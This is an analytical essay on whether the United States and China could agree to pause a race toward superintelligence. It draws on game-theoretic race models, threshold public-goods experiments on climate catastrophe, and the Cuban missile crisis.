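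A smaller prize for winning also lowers the thresholds for pausing. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. A greater risk can raise them, because in the model riskier racing also builds capability faster. If the risk of catastrophe from racing is 30% instead of 15%, the boost in capability also doubles, and the threshold for pausing against a rival that races rises to 21.

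### Why the two models disagree

Tan assumes that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy anyway and the risk of catastrophe will be the same. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses may still win, and that its system will then be safe. In the example with equal states, a pause by one state lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%, because that state still has an 18% chance of winning. If *C* is large enough, even this reduction of 2.7 percentage points outweighs the lost chance of victory.

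The size of that effect depends heavily on σ, as the next table shows for equal states and *W* = 1.

| σ | Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | Assurance game begins at | Both pause without trust at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | *C* = 2.2 | *C* = 53 |
| 0.1 | 18% | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 32% | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

Nobody has measured σ, and modest changes in it move the last threshold from about 2 to more than 50. The model is a good guide to whether each quantity makes a pause more or less likely, but we can't use it to estimate how much the two governments would have to fear catastrophe before both paused.

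The word "pause" is also misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely. That is a slow and careful race. A moratorium would stop development altogether, and a state that had stopped could not win. Its payoff against a racing rival would be −0.15*C*, compared with 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it raced too. The difference is 0.425 whatever the value of *C*, which is Tan's cancellation effect, so neither state would halt alone, however much it feared a catastrophe. If a mutual halt is still worth 0.5, it can last once *C* exceeds 2.33, but the game is then an assurance game, in which each state halts only if it expects the other to. The paper's title refers to a moratorium, but its equations support a weaker claim than the paper makes, namely that a moratorium can be in both states' interest if they trust each other.

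Tan himself notes that his model begins when the race is already under way, whereas others describe an earlier moment when the players can still choose whether to enter it. "Under way" is too loose, since the United States and China are already competing and neither seems ready to deploy superintelligence. It matters more whether a state that slows down could still finish first. In the early years of a race, when many approaches are open and nobody knows which will work, a state that slows down often could still win, so the assumption of Roussel and colleagues is reasonable. Once a rival has a system ready to deploy, holding back no longer affects how safe that system is, and Tan's assumption fits better.

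The two countries may also be in different positions at the same time. If the United States slowed down but used up only part of its lead of about seven months, it would probably still win, and with a safer system. In the example with a 90% favourite, a lone Chinese pause would lower the risk only from 15% to 14.6%, so Tan's assumption already nearly holds for the laggard. But both models leave out the possibility that the loser's own system could cause a catastrophe, which would favour restraint even at the end of a race.

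### Earlier models of the race

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, and the team with the highest score for skill minus caution wins. The more careful the winner, the less likely a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are. Defeat is as bad as a disaster only when hostility is at its greatest. In that case, *C* is zero in the notation above, and two equal states with *W* = 1 would race. Roussel and colleagues get their mutual pause largely by allowing *C* to rise.

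The older paper is best known for finding that, in its model, a race is always safest when no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Suppose two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and skill can count for up to twice as much as abandoning all caution. If neither team knows anyone's skill, the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances. If everyone's skill is public, the risk is 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes less care in order to stay in front. Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, however, particularly if the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. More teams usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk under complete ignorance rises from zero to 60%.

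Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, return to the question of trust. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the careful one comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

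(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if *c* is larger. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 24. But since both countries pay *c* even when the careful one wins, a lone act of caution doesn't make anyone safer. Against a rival that accelerates, *c* drops out of the comparison just as *D* does in Tan's model, so a mutual race is always possible and no cost is high enough to make a country hold back alone.

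The RAND researchers also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and AI earns returns before then. In the same example with a cost of 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is 10%, careful development needs to earn only about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 14 more. Restraint is therefore easiest while AGI still seems far away. But faster development probably earns more in the short run too, in which case these earlier returns add to the temptation to accelerate. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that risks that accumulate along the way could also create conditions for cooperation.

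Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view by starting from the premises of the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, a rival that expected to lose might attack first, unless it could steal enough research to keep up, in which case racing would be pointless. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would give a few people enormous power over their own country and make a coup more likely. A safe win would then be worth less than it seems, so a smaller *C* would be enough to make a state pause. Two entries in their payoff table are swapped, which makes holding back the better choice even against a racing rival. Correcting them produces the assurance game they describe.

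This paper and the RAND report both recommend verifying that a rival is keeping its promise. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but they were concerned with information about how far a rival has got. In practice it would be hard to provide one kind of information without the other, because an inspector who could confirm that a laboratory had stopped would also see how close it was to success. Disclosure is safest after both sides have agreed to hold back, and most dangerous when they are close together in the race and have no agreement.

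### What each side says about catastrophe

In the example with equal states, a *C* of 8.86 means that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is almost nine times the gap between victory and defeat. People who think seriously about extinction may find that number low. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. But a government also has to believe the danger is real before it will pause.

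Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading. They cite a 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause in AI training, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. More recently, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author had an AI agent look up the figures. All this polling is American, and it is little evidence of how people would weigh the danger against a Chinese victory, which is the comparison that matters in the model.

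The heads of the laboratories are franker about the danger than most politicians. The same post reports that Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considers it "probably non-negligible". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman said progress "should be slower" and that American competition was no excuse for recklessness. It also reported that, the same month, the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. They all went on building AI, which is consistent with an assurance game without trust, but also with a belief that their own company is the safest.

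Xi has become more outspoken. In July he attended China's World AI Conference for the first time and called for AI that is "secure and controllable", with warning and emergency systems (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows*). He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security to put their own safety above that of others. In September, a day after Chinese authorities issued the third version of their AI safety framework, a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of the need to stop AI "getting out of control". It is less clear that Beijing has extinction in mind. *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), a summary of the July speech by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the question of how to live with thinking machines alongside ethics and unequal access to AI.

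At the White House in September, Xi again asked that AI remain under human control. Lawmakers and industry leaders had urged Trump to use the meeting to pursue a safety framework, but he said beforehand that he would not negotiate any limits. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to keep talking, but by late 2026 neither had slowed its own developers.

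Neither government is acting as if it expected a catastrophe. China's spokesman said Beijing gives equal weight to development and security, and Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) describes heavy state investment in chips, models and consumer products. But this conduct doesn't show how much either government fears a catastrophe. Two equal states in the model might race with *C* at 1 because they hardly care about the danger, or with *C* at 8 because neither trusts the other. Trump's remark about China's position suggests he expects no restraint from Beijing, which would be reason enough to race in the second case. Domestic politics may matter more than indifference or distrust. Roussel and colleagues admit that they treat a country as a single player, but an American president's party has to win elections every few years, and a catastrophe may seem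 further off than the next election.

### Whether China is racing, and for what

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is bent on racing. They argue that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that this could provoke Beijing into a contest the United States might lose. The RAND report partly supports this view, citing evidence that the United States may be more interested in building the most advanced models and China in using AI across its economy. This is consistent with China's own figures, reported by Hürriyet Daily News, which show that daily AI use there, measured in the units of text that models process, has risen more than a thousandfold in two years.

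However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment. This is not a state programme, but companies have mainly led the American race too. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, reads Xi's appearance at the July conference as part of an effort to make AI central to China's geopolitical strategy. That could mean economic influence and leadership in setting rules, neither of which requires superintelligence.

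If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States has less reason to hurry than its politicians think. By the formulas above, a frontrunner with more than about an 81% chance of winning gains nothing by racing against a laggard that pauses, even when *C* is zero. But China isn't pausing either. Its laboratories are building advanced models as well as cheap ones, and a government that now cares mostly about wide use of AI could change its priorities if superintelligence seemed close. Roussel and colleagues model only two choices and suggest adding a third, in which a state keeps developing AI but takes more care. Something like this third choice may be the most realistic form of restraint for both countries.

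Doubts about the prize matter at least as much as doubts about China's intentions. For two equal states with σ at 0.1, neither gains by racing alone if *W* is below about 0.39, even if *C* is zero. Mutual restraint would therefore be stable without any special fear of catastrophe if the loser kept more than about 61% of the value of a safe win. Abraham and colleagues also consider a second-mover advantage, in which the laggard benefits from the leader's work without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. If that advantage were large enough to make *B* greater than *A*, there would be no reason to accelerate. Showing the two governments that the loser would keep most of the gains might therefore slow the race as much as convincing them that it could kill everyone.

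## Experiments on avoiding a catastrophe whose threshold is unknown

The models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues give each state a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, but the danger probably depends on how far AI development goes, and nobody knows where it becomes too great. Climate policy has the same difficulty, because countries must cut emissions enough to avoid a disaster without knowing how much is enough. Economists and psychologists have turned this problem into a game that people play for money. Groups that know exactly what they must pay to avoid a shared loss usually pay it. When the amount could lie anywhere in a wide range, most groups pay too little, although later experiments have complicated that finding.

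### The chip game

The best-known version comes from Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2012. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1.00 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, no matter who bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so nobody could lose money overall.

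The cheap chips stand for ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the students heard nothing about the climate. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone could see these figures, but nobody had to stick to them. All ten then bought their chips at the same time, without knowing what the others were doing. They had practised five times with different partners but played the real game only once.

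Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips and that the loss was €15. Others knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Others knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The remaining groups knew neither. After the students bought their chips, a spinning wheel on a computer screen picked the unknown numbers, with every value in the range equally likely.

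| | Both known | Loss unknown | Threshold unknown | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proposal for the group | 151.9 | 149.1 | 166.3 | 167.0 |
| Average pledge per student | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average number of chips bought by the group | 150.9 | 155.5 | 77.2 | 79.9 |
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold cut purchases roughly in half. Nine of the ten groups that knew only the loss bought no more than 100 chips, which made catastrophe certain. The tenth bought 107, which left a 93% chance of catastrophe, and it lost when the wheel was spun. When both numbers were unknown, three groups reduced the risk, but only to 91%, 86% and 80%, and they also lost. Two groups that knew both numbers failed, in each case because one student bought far fewer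 chips than promised.

The students who didn't know the threshold proposed more than the others but bought much less. When only the threshold was unknown, 82% of them broke their pledges, compared with 2% when both numbers were known. Only 29% proposed 200 chips, the one total that would have made their group safe. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had chosen their proposals to set a realistic target or to get others to buy more. Two thirds said they had also made their pledges to get others to buy more. Students who knew both numbers mostly used their pledges to tell the others what they meant to do.

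Misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure. The students who knew the loss but not the threshold estimated the threshold at 151 on average, almost exactly the middle of the range. Few of them regretted their choices, and half said they didn't wish at all that they had chosen differently.

### Why buying more chips did not pay

Suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200 chips and the group has already bought at least 100. One more chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each of the ten members, a hundredth of the €15 each would lose in a catastrophe. Each member also receives €0.05 for every chip bought, so a chip that costs the buyer €1.00 returns €0.20 to each member and €2.00 to the group. Every member therefore wants the others to buy more chips but loses €0.80 by buying one.

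If all ten students buy all their cheap chips, they reach exactly 100, the bottom of the range. Up to that point, a chip doesn't reduce the risk and returns only €0.05, so buying one for €0.10 loses money, though it would be profitable if the chip returned €0.20. Nobody gains from expensive chips either, so a group of students who cared only about their own money would buy nothing.

The calculation changes when the threshold is known to be 150, because the chip that reaches it saves its buyer the whole €15. The next table shows how much one student would end up with on average, excluding the €20 that nobody could spend.

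| | Threshold of 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys an equal share of what the group needs to be safe | €12.50 | €10.00 |
| The others do so, but this student buys whatever pays best | €2.75 | €18.00 |
| Nobody buys anything | −€4.00 | −€4.00 |

A student who cheats loses €9.75 if the threshold is known but gains €8.00 if it is unknown. Knowing the threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is why students who knew it could trust each other's pledges.

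The students were less selfish than the theory predicts. When only the threshold was unknown, 30% bought nothing, but 36% bought exactly ten chips, which cost each of them €1 and earned the group €5. Buying ten chips did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because even if everyone in a group did so, the group only reached the bottom of the range of possible thresholds.

The finding about the size of the loss is narrower than it seems, because the loss never fell below €10. Even that was enough to make cheating a bad idea when the threshold was known. No group had to decide how to respond to a danger that might prove harmless, which is how many people see the risk from AI.

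### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

If the possible thresholds cover a range of *R* chips, each chip within that range returns €0.05 + €15/*R* to its buyer. An expensive chip is worth buying if this comes to at least €1.00, so *R* can be no larger than

15 / (1.00 − 0.05) = 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). They ran the game with 300 new students and three narrower ranges, and compared the results with two versions from their earlier experiment.

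| Threshold | Return on an expensive chip within the range | Chips needed for safety | Average bought | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | — | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
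| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold could lie anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, every group was certain to suffer the catastrophe, because even the most generous group bought only 139. When the range was 145 to 155, even the six groups that fell short of safety had between a 30% and an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Ten people can't divide 155 chips equally, so the students facing this narrower range also had no obvious fair share to agree on, a difficulty the theory ignores.

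How precisely people must know a threshold before they will cooperate depends on how much they stand to lose, so the figure of about 10% from these experiments is not a general rule. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would return €1.00 even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and it would pay each student to buy a full share if the others did. Barrett and Dannenberg never tried a loss that large, so nobody knows whether real groups would cooperate in that case.

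On this point, the chip game is closer to Roussel and colleagues' model than to Tan's, because each purchase can slightly reduce the danger. The prospect of a severe enough catastrophe could therefore offset the effect of considerable uncertainty about its threshold.

### Warnings halfway through the game

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as people get closer to it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information could help a group avoid catastrophe if it had started out knowing very little about the threshold. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended up below the threshold, every player lost 90% of their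 remaining money. The players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds, and after each round they could see what everyone had paid.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of these groups learned unexpectedly that it was between $84 and $156, which reduced the range by 70%. Another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132, a reduction of 90%.

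| | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | $119.0 | 90% | 90% |
| Range of $0 to $240 throughout | $101.4 | 30% | 42% |
| Range cut by 70% | $109.4 | 40% | 38% |
| Range cut by 90% | $124.2 | 70% | 61% |

In the middle column, every group is measured against the same standard, while in the last column each group is measured against the range it faced at the end. By either measure, the vaguer warning made no reliable difference. The precise warning more than doubled the share of groups that reached $120, but with only ten groups of each kind, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. The evidence that people reacted to the precise warning is much stronger, because groups that got it paid clearly more in the last five rounds than groups that got no warning.

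Still, only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid $132, the top of the range and the amount needed to be safe. Most groups seem to have aimed for the middle. A group that paid $120 had an even chance of catastrophe, so each member could expect to keep about $11. If each member had paid another $2, they would all have kept $18.

The groups that did not learn the threshold are harder to judge. To be certain of avoiding catastrophe, they would have needed to pay $240, all the money they had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group acting as one would have paid about $107 and accepted a 56% chance of disaster. These groups paid nearly that much, $101 on average. They failed mainly because safety cost too much, and cheating seems to have played only a small part. In the chip game, by contrast, complete safety was well worth its price to the group, but the students still wouldn't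 pay for it.

Players in all these games knew the odds as well as the range. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) also tested groups that didn't know the odds. It used much the same game, with 180 students and 13 possible thresholds from €0 to €240. In the version with unknown odds, a student in another room distributed 52 balls among these thresholds however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A ball drawn at random after the game then set the threshold. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did worse when they knew only the odds, and worst when they didn't know those either. Groups that didn't know the threshold did better if members committed early and credibly, which suggests that a first step that requires one government to give something up might achieve more than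 a promise.

### A threshold closer than expected

In the experiments above, each warning told the players that the threshold was about where they already thought it was. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested warnings that it was much nearer, using a similar online game with 750 adults in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. Some groups first believed they needed between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that they needed either 135 to 165 or 145 to 155.

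Both warnings led people to contribute much more, but neither clearly made them safer at the new threshold. Only 28% of groups given the vaguer warning and 36% of those given the more precise one contributed at least 150 tokens, compared with 28% of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. All groups given the precise warning reached the old target of 100, compared with 80% of groups given no warning. The precise warning may have helped, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

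The rules of the game explain much of this. Five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in total during the last five rounds. A group that had contributed 50 by halfway, thinking it needed about 100 in all, could reach 150 only if every member contributed the maximum in every remaining round. The experiment therefore shows more about how a late warning harms a group's chances than about people's willingness to act on one.

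Only 64% of groups that knew from the start they needed exactly 150 tokens reached that total, whereas every group that needed exactly 100 succeeded. Cooperation is less rewarding when the threshold is high. Players in a successful group end up with an average of 10 tokens each at the higher threshold and 20 at the lower one, while players in a group that contributes nothing end up with 4 each. If avoiding an AI catastrophe meant giving up most of AI's potential benefits, knowing the threshold might not be enough to stop the race.

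Among the groups with the lower threshold, those that knew only that it was between 50 and 150 tokens contributed no less than those that knew it was 100. This result fits least well with the earlier experiments, and Hurlstone and colleagues think the reason is that the range was narrower than in earlier games of this kind. According to their model, a group acting as one would contribute about 119 tokens when unsure and 100 when certain, so uncertainty can justify extra caution if the group has enough for a safety margin. The players could also watch each other over ten rounds, unlike the students who bought chips only once. An unknown threshold makes cooperation harder in most of these experiments but doesn't always destroy it.

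The pledges players made at the start were a poor guide to what they eventually paid, but those made halfway through were generally much better. Governments that promise restraint before they have much evidence about the danger should probably expect to renew their promises when that evidence arrives.

### From poker chips to AI

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment didn't know that the game was about the climate, so the researchers describe the results as "equally applicable to other situations" in which people must act together to avoid a dangerous threshold. They give space debris, resistance to antibiotics and overfishing as examples. AI resembles these in one important way, since governments can't negotiate where the catastrophe threshold lies. Like the students, American and Chinese leaders have agreed on a common aim, in their case human control of AI, and then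 done little about it, though this may be because they think the danger is remote.

The incentive calculation applies to AI better than the numbers do. Suppose AI development consists of 100 steps, one of which will cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which. Before anyone starts, each step has only a 1% chance of being the fatal one, while its benefits may be large and immediate. A government that considers each step separately could find a good reason to take every one. Unlike the students, it would see that the earlier steps had done no harm. That should make it more careful, because after 90 safe steps the next one has a 10% chance of being fatal. In practice, a long run of harmless steps may instead persuade people that there is no danger.

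The AI race is harder than the chip game in several ways. A student who refused to buy a chip saved its price but gained no power over anyone else. If keeping an expensive chip also brought a prize of €1.00, the widest threshold range that still allowed cooperation would fall from 15.8 chips to 7.7, so a threshold known only to lie between 145 and 155 would be too uncertain. A state that expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would be competing for a much larger prize.

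The students also knew that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and nobody can give a comparable range for AI. The work of Dannenberg and colleagues suggests that this kind of ignorance makes a catastrophe harder to avoid, although even their players knew the highest and lowest possible thresholds. The students' chips were added together, so one student could buy extra to make up for another who bought too few. But if a single AI project is enough to cause the catastrophe, caution in one country can't make up for recklessness in the other. The more this is true, the closer the race comes to Tan's assumption that one side achieves nothing by holding back alone.

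Other differences should make cooperation easier for the United States and China. They are only two players, though their companies also compete among themselves, and individual and group interests conflict in fewer cases with two players than with ten. When the threshold is between 100 and 200, a group of ten gains from one member buying an expensive chip if the catastrophe would take more than €5 from each person, but the buyer gains only if it would take more than €95. Between those figures, the purchase helps the group but leaves the buyer worse off. With two players and the same prices, this range starts at €45 instead of €5. The two governments can also respond to each other over many years, and an uncertain threshold did less harm in the ten-round games than in the one-round chip game.

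The stakes are the most obvious difference. The behavior of students who might lose €15 can't show how a president would weigh the risk of extinction. A government that took that risk seriously would have far more reason to hold back than any of these players, and by the formula it could tolerate much more uncertainty about the threshold. It would also have advisers and intelligence agencies, but it would have to satisfy generals, companies and voters. The players' age is a smaller worry, because the online adults, who were 40 on average, also cooperated less when they were unsure of a high threshold.

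For AI, a warning might come from tests of what the systems can do or from accidents. A frightening accident could convince both governments that the danger is real without showing how much further they can safely go. In these experiments, that kind of knowledge did little good. Tan also doubts that such accidents would slow the race, but for a different reason. Precise warnings did at least change how people behaved in the experiments, and a later section considers whether anyone can measure AI progress well enough to give one. Vague knowledge still has some value. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

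If fear of the catastrophe isn't enough, governments can add a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. In the chip game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a fine of just over €8 for buying fewer than 20 chips would make it worthwhile for each student to buy all 20, provided the others did too. The fine would work because students would know exactly what triggers it, even without knowing the catastrophe threshold. Two governments could likewise agree on a limit well short of where they think the danger might begin. But an experimenter would count the students' chips and collect the fine, whereas the United States and China would have to monitor and punish each other.

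## The Cuban missile crisis and the unclear triggers of the nuclear standoff

The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades watching and threatening each other with nuclear weapons without using them, and they did so without clear knowledge of what would start a nuclear war. In October 1962, when they probably came closest to one, each had misjudged what the other would tolerate. American leaders were also preparing to attack Soviet forces in Cuba without knowing that those forces had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. A common explanation for the nuclear peace is that both countries knew exactly what would start a war and avoided it. If that were true, the peace would offer little hope for AI, where nobody knows which steps are dangerous.

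### Kennedy's September warnings

In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which had survived an American-backed invasion the year before, and to make up for an American lead in long-range missiles. The United States had already placed missiles near Soviet territory. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* treats these missiles as one cause of the crisis and counts 60 in Britain, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey.

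Soviet ships began carrying troops and equipment to Cuba in July. On 29 August an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed eight sites for anti-aircraft missiles there. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) describes the political pressure this put on President John F. Kennedy. Two Republican senators were accusing him of hiding a Soviet missile base from the public, and he had reason to fear that news of the eight sites would leak.

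On 4 September Kennedy published what his government knew and listed what it had not found, including an organised Soviet combat force and "offensive ground-to-ground missiles". If that changed, he said, "the gravest issues would arise" (Teaching American History, *Statement on Cuba*). He made it fairly clear what he would not accept, but was deliberately vague about how he would respond. He repeated the warning on 13 September, but added that military action was not required for the moment (summarised in Realtime1960s, *JFK Military Action on Cuba Unjustified Right Now*).

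When Kennedy gave his first warning, the Soviet operation to put missiles in Cuba was months old and the ships were at sea. Khrushchev didn't call them back, and he decided to send short-range rockets with nuclear warheads as well. The first of the missiles arrived in Cuba in mid-September. A threat is much more likely to stop a government from starting something than to make it give up what it has already begun.

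Each side had also misread the other. Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles in November, after the American congressional elections, and expected Kennedy to tolerate them once it was too late to stop them. The CIA concluded on 19 September that the Soviets were unlikely to risk putting missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy seems to have thought so too. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, later said that the president had drawn the line at a point he believed the Soviets would not cross. Sorensen suggested that Kennedy might have drawn it at 100 missiles if he had known the Soviets were sending 40.

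A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October. When Kennedy saw the evidence two days later, he told his advisers that he should have said in September that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. He had instead drawn a red line, which failed to keep the missiles out and made them harder to accept, because he thought that doing nothing would now invite further challenges.

### Five lines and how they fared

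On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House. His *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting* describes how he passed on the Khrushchevs' regards to the Kennedy family before setting out the Soviet position on Cuba. Kennedy read him the September warning aloud but did not mention the photographs.

Four days later Kennedy told the nation about the missiles. In *President John F. Kennedy's Speech Announcing the Quarantine Against Cuba* (1962), he quoted a Soviet statement of 11 September that the arms sent to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes", and called it false. In the transcript at The History Place, he lists his own two warnings among the things Moscow had defied. He announced a naval quarantine to stop ships from bringing more weapons to the island. He also said he would treat any nuclear missile launched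 from Cuba against a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack on the United States, and retaliate in full against the Soviet Union.

The table compares five of the lines that American leaders drew before and during the crisis.

| What Moscow must not do | How clear the line was | What happened | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put offensive missiles in Cuba | Clear and public | Soviet forces installed them secretly | Quarantine, then a bargain |
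| Send an organised combat force | Clear and public | More than 40,000 troops arrived | Little, as the missiles came first |
| Ship weapons through the quarantine | Clear and public, with flexible enforcement | Ships carrying missiles turned back | The navy let a tanker through and searched a freighter |
| Shoot at spy planes | Agreed in private | A Soviet missile brought down a U-2 | No reprisal |
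| Launch a nuclear missile from Cuba | Clear and public | Nobody launched one | None needed |

How clearly Kennedy stated a line did not determine whether it held. Soviet forces crossed the first two although he had stated them openly, mainly because Khrushchev thought he could do so unseen. The quarantine was easier to monitor because the navy could see the ships. It held largely because both leaders gave way a little. Khrushchev publicly rejected it but ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn around. Kennedy let the first tanker that reached the line through, which gave Khrushchev more time to think. Even so, a ship carrying nuclear warheads had hurried into a Cuban port the day before the quarantine began.

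### 27 October

On 23 October Kennedy's advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the site that had fired it. Kennedy kept the final decision for himself. On 27 October a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Several advisers wanted to carry out the plan.

Kennedy refused to order an air strike on the day an American U-2 was shot down over Cuba. He didn't know whether Moscow had ordered the attack, and Khrushchev had just sent two letters offering terms. A strike would probably have killed Soviet soldiers and forced Khrushchev to respond. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without asking Moscow, so a reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for a decision he hadn't made. Moscow later told the officers that they had been too hasty.

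The plan also seems unlikely to have deterred anyone, because the Soviets didn't know about it. That evening the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American forces would fire back if there was another attack. He also promised privately that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. The unpunished attack may have helped the Americans, because Khrushchev had to expect retaliation at any moment and could see that he was losing control of his own forces. His son described the shooting as a turning point, though Khrushchev's memoirs give it less weight. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba.

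Two other incidents on 27 October involved no decision by either leader. A U-2 on a flight to the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Strong winds had also blown a U-2 over the Soviet island of Sakhalin on 30 August. Naftali and Zelikow print the discussion, held on the day of Kennedy's first warning about Cuba, in which he and his advisers worked out an explanation for the August flight. Moscow had only protested that flight, but in late October it could have mistaken a stray plane for the start of an attack.

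American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the crew seems not to have known. The Americans also did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, helped calm him. Orlov told this story 40 years later and other Soviet officers have disputed parts of it, so it is uncertain how close the captain came to firing.

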